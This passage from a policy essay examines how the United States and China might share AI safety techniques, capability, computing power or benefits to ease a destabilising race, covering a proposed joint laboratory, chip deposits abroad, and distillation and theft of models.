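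RAND adds that sharing safety technology may encourage countries to take more risks, as better brakes may encourage people to drive faster. American officials decided against sharing nuclear locks with Pakistan partly because they feared that Pakistan would then keep its weapons at higher readiness. The payoffs in Abraham and colleagues' model show when this objection applies. If a catastrophe lowers each country's payoff by 30, two countries that trust each other can both stay careful and receive 60 each. If shared safety techniques reduce that loss to 10, both accelerate and receive 50 each. But if they were going to accelerate anyway, the same techniques raise their payoffs from 30 to 50. Sharing safety techniques is therefore a good idea when a race is already well under way, as it is at the end of 2026, and riskier when fear of an accident is holding it back.

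*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reasonably proposes that a state could share safety techniques provided that they lower the overall risk and reveal no commercial or military secrets. Its example is techniques that reliably stop a system from copying or improving itself without human approval. RAND would rather begin with subjects such as incident reporting, where China has practical experience that the United States lacks. It considers the objection that Chinese researchers will discover most American methods anyway, but answers that a delay of a few months could matter if progress speeds up.

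RAND also stresses that Soviet and American experts had dealt with each other before they discussed locks. It says a lack of such contact hampered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. Contact between experts is also easy to lose. China and the United States opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing ten years ago, but their rivalry has since derailed official cooperation there. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, held a meeting at the centre in July to keep the two countries' experts talking.

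### A joint laboratory

Two governments could also keep either from pulling ahead by building their best AI together. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) start from the premise that anyone can copy a model at almost no cost. If the leader gave its rival every new model, neither would gain a decisive advantage, but the leader could secretly build a better model and share the inferior one. They therefore propose a single laboratory, backed by both governments and better than any other in the world, so that each country knows it has the best model.

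They suggest merging two leading companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. The governments would put their AI investment into the new laboratory, which would produce one basic model and adapt it separately for each country. Leaks between American and Chinese researchers would no longer matter. The two countries would also each get roughly half of the computing power for running the models, since a model is of little use to a country with one ten-thousandth of its rival's chips.

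Goldstein and Salib prefer sharing technology to disarmament because AI has so many civilian uses. A country that gives up advanced AI also gives up the medicines and wealth it might have produced, whereas scrapping missiles frees money for hospitals.

Dividing the computing power is probably the hardest part. Suppose the United States had 80 units and China had 20. An equal division would require the United States to hand over 30 units, more than China's entire stock. If the chips stayed in the United States, the American government could seize them in a crisis. If they moved to China, the United States would have given its main rival the scarcest input in the race, which China could use for its own projects.

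The laboratory also has to stay the best in the world, but companies such as Anthropic and Google would have little reason to stay behind it. Each government could also take a copy of the joint model and keep improving it in secret. Both would start from the same point, but the one with more hidden chips would pull ahead. The two governments would therefore still need inspections, although researchers who worked together every day might notice sooner if the other country's best people started to disappear.

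A joint laboratory would also frighten the countries outside it. Russia would face a superintelligence belonging to its two strongest competitors and would have the same reasons to attack that Delaney described. American allies might wonder what the United States had promised China. The internationally supervised recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for would leave out fewer states, but more governments could then copy the work, and each would have to be satisfied with its share.

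Another objection is that sharing would not address the cause of the race. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research centre, attributes the technology race to incompatible American and Chinese aims for the world order. If so, giving China better AI would help it pursue aims that Washington opposes. This is a strong argument against sharing to build friendship, but a weaker one against sharing to prevent an attack, because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed at least as deeply and still found it useful to limit missile defences. However, there is little sign that either government wants a bargain on this scale. Ferguson (2026) saw little prospect in June of any American–Chinese agreement on AI arms control.

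### What happens when the leader no longer needs to share

A leader can stop sharing once it is far ahead. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, and they think it is especially serious for financial commitments. An amount that looks enormous today may look trivial to a country that AI has made much richer. If the United States deposited 5% of its annual output with a neutral party, which it would forfeit if it attacked China, and its economy then grew by 20% a year, the deposit would be worth only about 2% of annual output after five years.

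The other danger is that a sincere leader will change his mind or lose office, which they call the type shift problem. Barnett and Scher reach a similar conclusion about promises to share the benefits of AI, and think hard commitments are probably technically infeasible.

One of Patell and Guest's more promising ideas is to deposit chips abroad. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country that it does not control and use them over the internet. If the United States attacked its rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The deposit could stay in place indefinitely, and its value would grow with the value of computing. A powerful enough aggressor might try to recapture its chips first, but it would have to surprise the host and the rival at the same time. Chips abroad would also be more exposed to sabotage, which may deter a government worried about attacks from depositing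 them.

Patell and Guest admit that no American government would accept such an arrangement today. They think smaller steps, such as diplomacy and stronger congressional control over first strikes, could still help, because a rival will not be certain that superintelligence brings dominance or that the United States would abuse it. The promise also may not have to be permanent, because if China expected to catch up in five years, it would need to believe in American restraint only for that long.

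Sharing benefits is therefore more useful in addition to sharing capability than in place of it, because shared capability reduces how much the weaker state has to trust the leader.

### Open weights, theft and distillation

Capability already passes from the leading American companies to China without any agreement, and often against the companies' will. Some companies publish model weights for anyone to download. Spies may steal weights that companies keep secret. Developers can also distill a stronger model, which means training their own model on its outputs, and this requires only ordinary access to the stronger model.

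These routes help explain why the gap is so small. On 3 December 2026, Sebastian Raschka estimated it at about three months for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated the gap between open and closed models in hacking ability at six to seven months.

In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that an American official considered it the main reason China had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, blocking distillation would widen the gap and could revive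 fears that had eased as the gap narrowed.

Published weights solve part of the problem of trust, because the publisher cannot take them back. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that releasing weights is irreversible, which is also the main objection to doing so, since the recipients include terrorists as well as rival governments. Third countries benefit too, but they get a model without the chips to run it on a large scale or any promise of the next one. China hopes to meet those needs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute* describes Xi's plan to make China the world's leading supplier of AI, which would let it share benefits with other countries on its own terms.

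### Who feels safer when the gap closes?

A smaller gap should calm the follower. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts do not expect a severe strategic disadvantage soon, which is consistent with this, although they may just be sceptical about superintelligence. A smaller gap seems less likely to calm the leader. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argued that China's progress was a reason to cooperate, since the United States could no longer count on winning. American leaders mostly drew the opposite conclusion. President Trump called DeepSeek's R1 model a "wake-up call", and Dario Amodei used the model to argue for stronger export controls.

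In the shifting-power example, a leader with a 0.9 chance of winning a war has a motive to attack if it expects its rival to catch up completely. Fighting now is worth 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75 to the leader, but once the two are equal, the rival will concede at most 0.65. If the leader's chance of winning is only 0.7 when the rival starts to catch up, fighting is worth 0.55 and a peaceful bargain is possible. Theft or distillation that keeps two countries close from the beginning is therefore less dangerous than a sudden theft that wipes out a large lead. A leader loses less from covert sabotage than from war, so it might use sabotage to defend a smaller lead.

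The United States has so far responded to the narrowing gap with accusations and export controls, and is not publicly known to have attacked any Chinese AI project. But the three-month figure leaves out unreleased American models, so China may be further behind than it suggests. Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use, so if American companies kept their best systems in-house for research, Chinese developers could no longer learn from their outputs. The gap would then begin to widen just as a recursion was making it more dangerous. Theft would be one of the few ways left to close it, and if theft failed, China would have to choose between bargaining from a weak position and sabotage.
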